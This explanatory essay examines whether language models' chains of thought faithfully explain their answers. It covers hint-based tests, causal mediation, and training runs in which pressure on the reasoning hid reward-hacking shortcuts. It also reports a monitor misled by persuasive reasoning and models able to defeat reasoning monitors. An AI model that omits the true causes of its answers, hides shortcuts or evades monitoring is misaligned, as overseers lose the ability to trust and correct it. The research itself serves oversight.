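A language model's chain of thought is the text it generates before its final answer. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, this text can be one of the answer's causes, because the model processes it while producing the answer. But many other computations take place in each layer, and the text does not necessarily describe them, even though it can look like an ideal explanation that leads from the question through intermediate steps to the answer.

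The usual test plants a cause and checks whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose them, but their reasoning often left out the hint and gave invented arguments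 for the wrong answer.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept these results but dispute the conclusion. They argue that a text that omits the hint may be an incomplete account of the model's reasoning rather than a false one, because a computation spread over the whole network has to be compressed into words.

They first reproduced the negative result with three small open models and three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, the answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares next to the correct options. By the usual test, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. Then they applied other measures to the same chains. One replaces the whole chain of thought with "..." and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that the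 usual test had judged unfaithful passed, and in one setting 60% did. Another measure trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counts the chain as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that this measure could evaluate passed.

They also gave the models more attempts. Out of n sampled answers that switched to the hinted option, let c be the number whose reasoning mentions the hint. The chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is

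faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 for Google's small Gemma model at k = 16, but it stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference between hints as evidence that the professor's opinion shapes the reasoning even when the text doesn't mention it. That may be so. Somebody who wants to know why the model gave one particular answer has only the text from that run, however, and a franker text from another run explains a different answer.

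Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, with the chain of thought as the mediator. To measure the indirect effect, they gave the model the question without the hint, but with the chain of thought it had written when the hint was present. They then recorded how much more probable the hinted option became than with the one it had written without the hint. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, although the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. The effect was sometimes larger than the hint's direct effect and sometimes smaller.

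This refutes the claim that the model writes its reasoning only to justify an answer it has already chosen, but it doesn't show that the reasoning accurately explains the answer. A hint could lead the model to write bad arguments for B, and those arguments could then lead it to choose B. That chain of thought would pass the mediation test, but if it didn't mention the hint, it would mislead readers about why the model chose B. "Incompleteness" seems too mild a word for this omission, because the hint is what changed the answer.

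Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to detect mentions of the hint, but they report that its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. They repeated two of the comparisons using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

### Persuasive reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's own account of its reasoning can make another model worse at spotting its violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by Britain's AI safety institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of them when it had only the actions and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the checker missed more, so a persuasive chain of thought is only one possible cause. Exame also mentions research that found the opposite in other situations,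 where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

The reliability of written reasoning depends on training too. If a grader penalises a model for writing about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning:

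| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the direct pressure caused the drop in mentions. The percentages come from a single small run that was not part of any production model, so they may not hold elsewhere.

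At other companies, graders have seen the reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's graders also had access to the reasoning in some training runs, but OpenAI concluded that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. Accidental exposure therefore doesn't always have the effect Google measured.

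Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises Google's findings that the newer model's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This performance loss is a useful safeguard, since a model that needs to write down its reasoning to solve a problem has less room to hide it. The safeguard doesn't apply to easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything.

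### What the word "explanation" promises

Most surveys classify a method as an explanation based on the question it is meant to answer. This is a reasonable way to organise a literature, but it doesn't show whether the method finds the causes of a prediction or how many of them it covers. Guided Backpropagation, for example, is meant to show why a network chose a label, but its maps stay much the same after most of what determined the label is removed.

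An analysis of a model can be better supported than an explanation of one of its predictions. Testing on HANS showed that a trained copy of BERT got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. This result doesn't explain why BERT gave any particular answer, but anyone with the model and the test set can check it. A heatmap for one of those pairs might highlight "doctor". To interpret this, we would need to know which method produced the score, what baseline it used, and whether the score would hold if an unimportant word were deleted.

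Suppose the company with the toy classifier receives a complaint that the review "not bad" was classified as negative. Leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0, because the classifier's score stays at −0.5 if either is missing. This attribution is correct but doesn't help the company. A challenge set would show that the classifier fails on every review of this kind, so the developers would know what to fix. To learn why it fails, they would have to look at the weights and find that "bad" has no weight.
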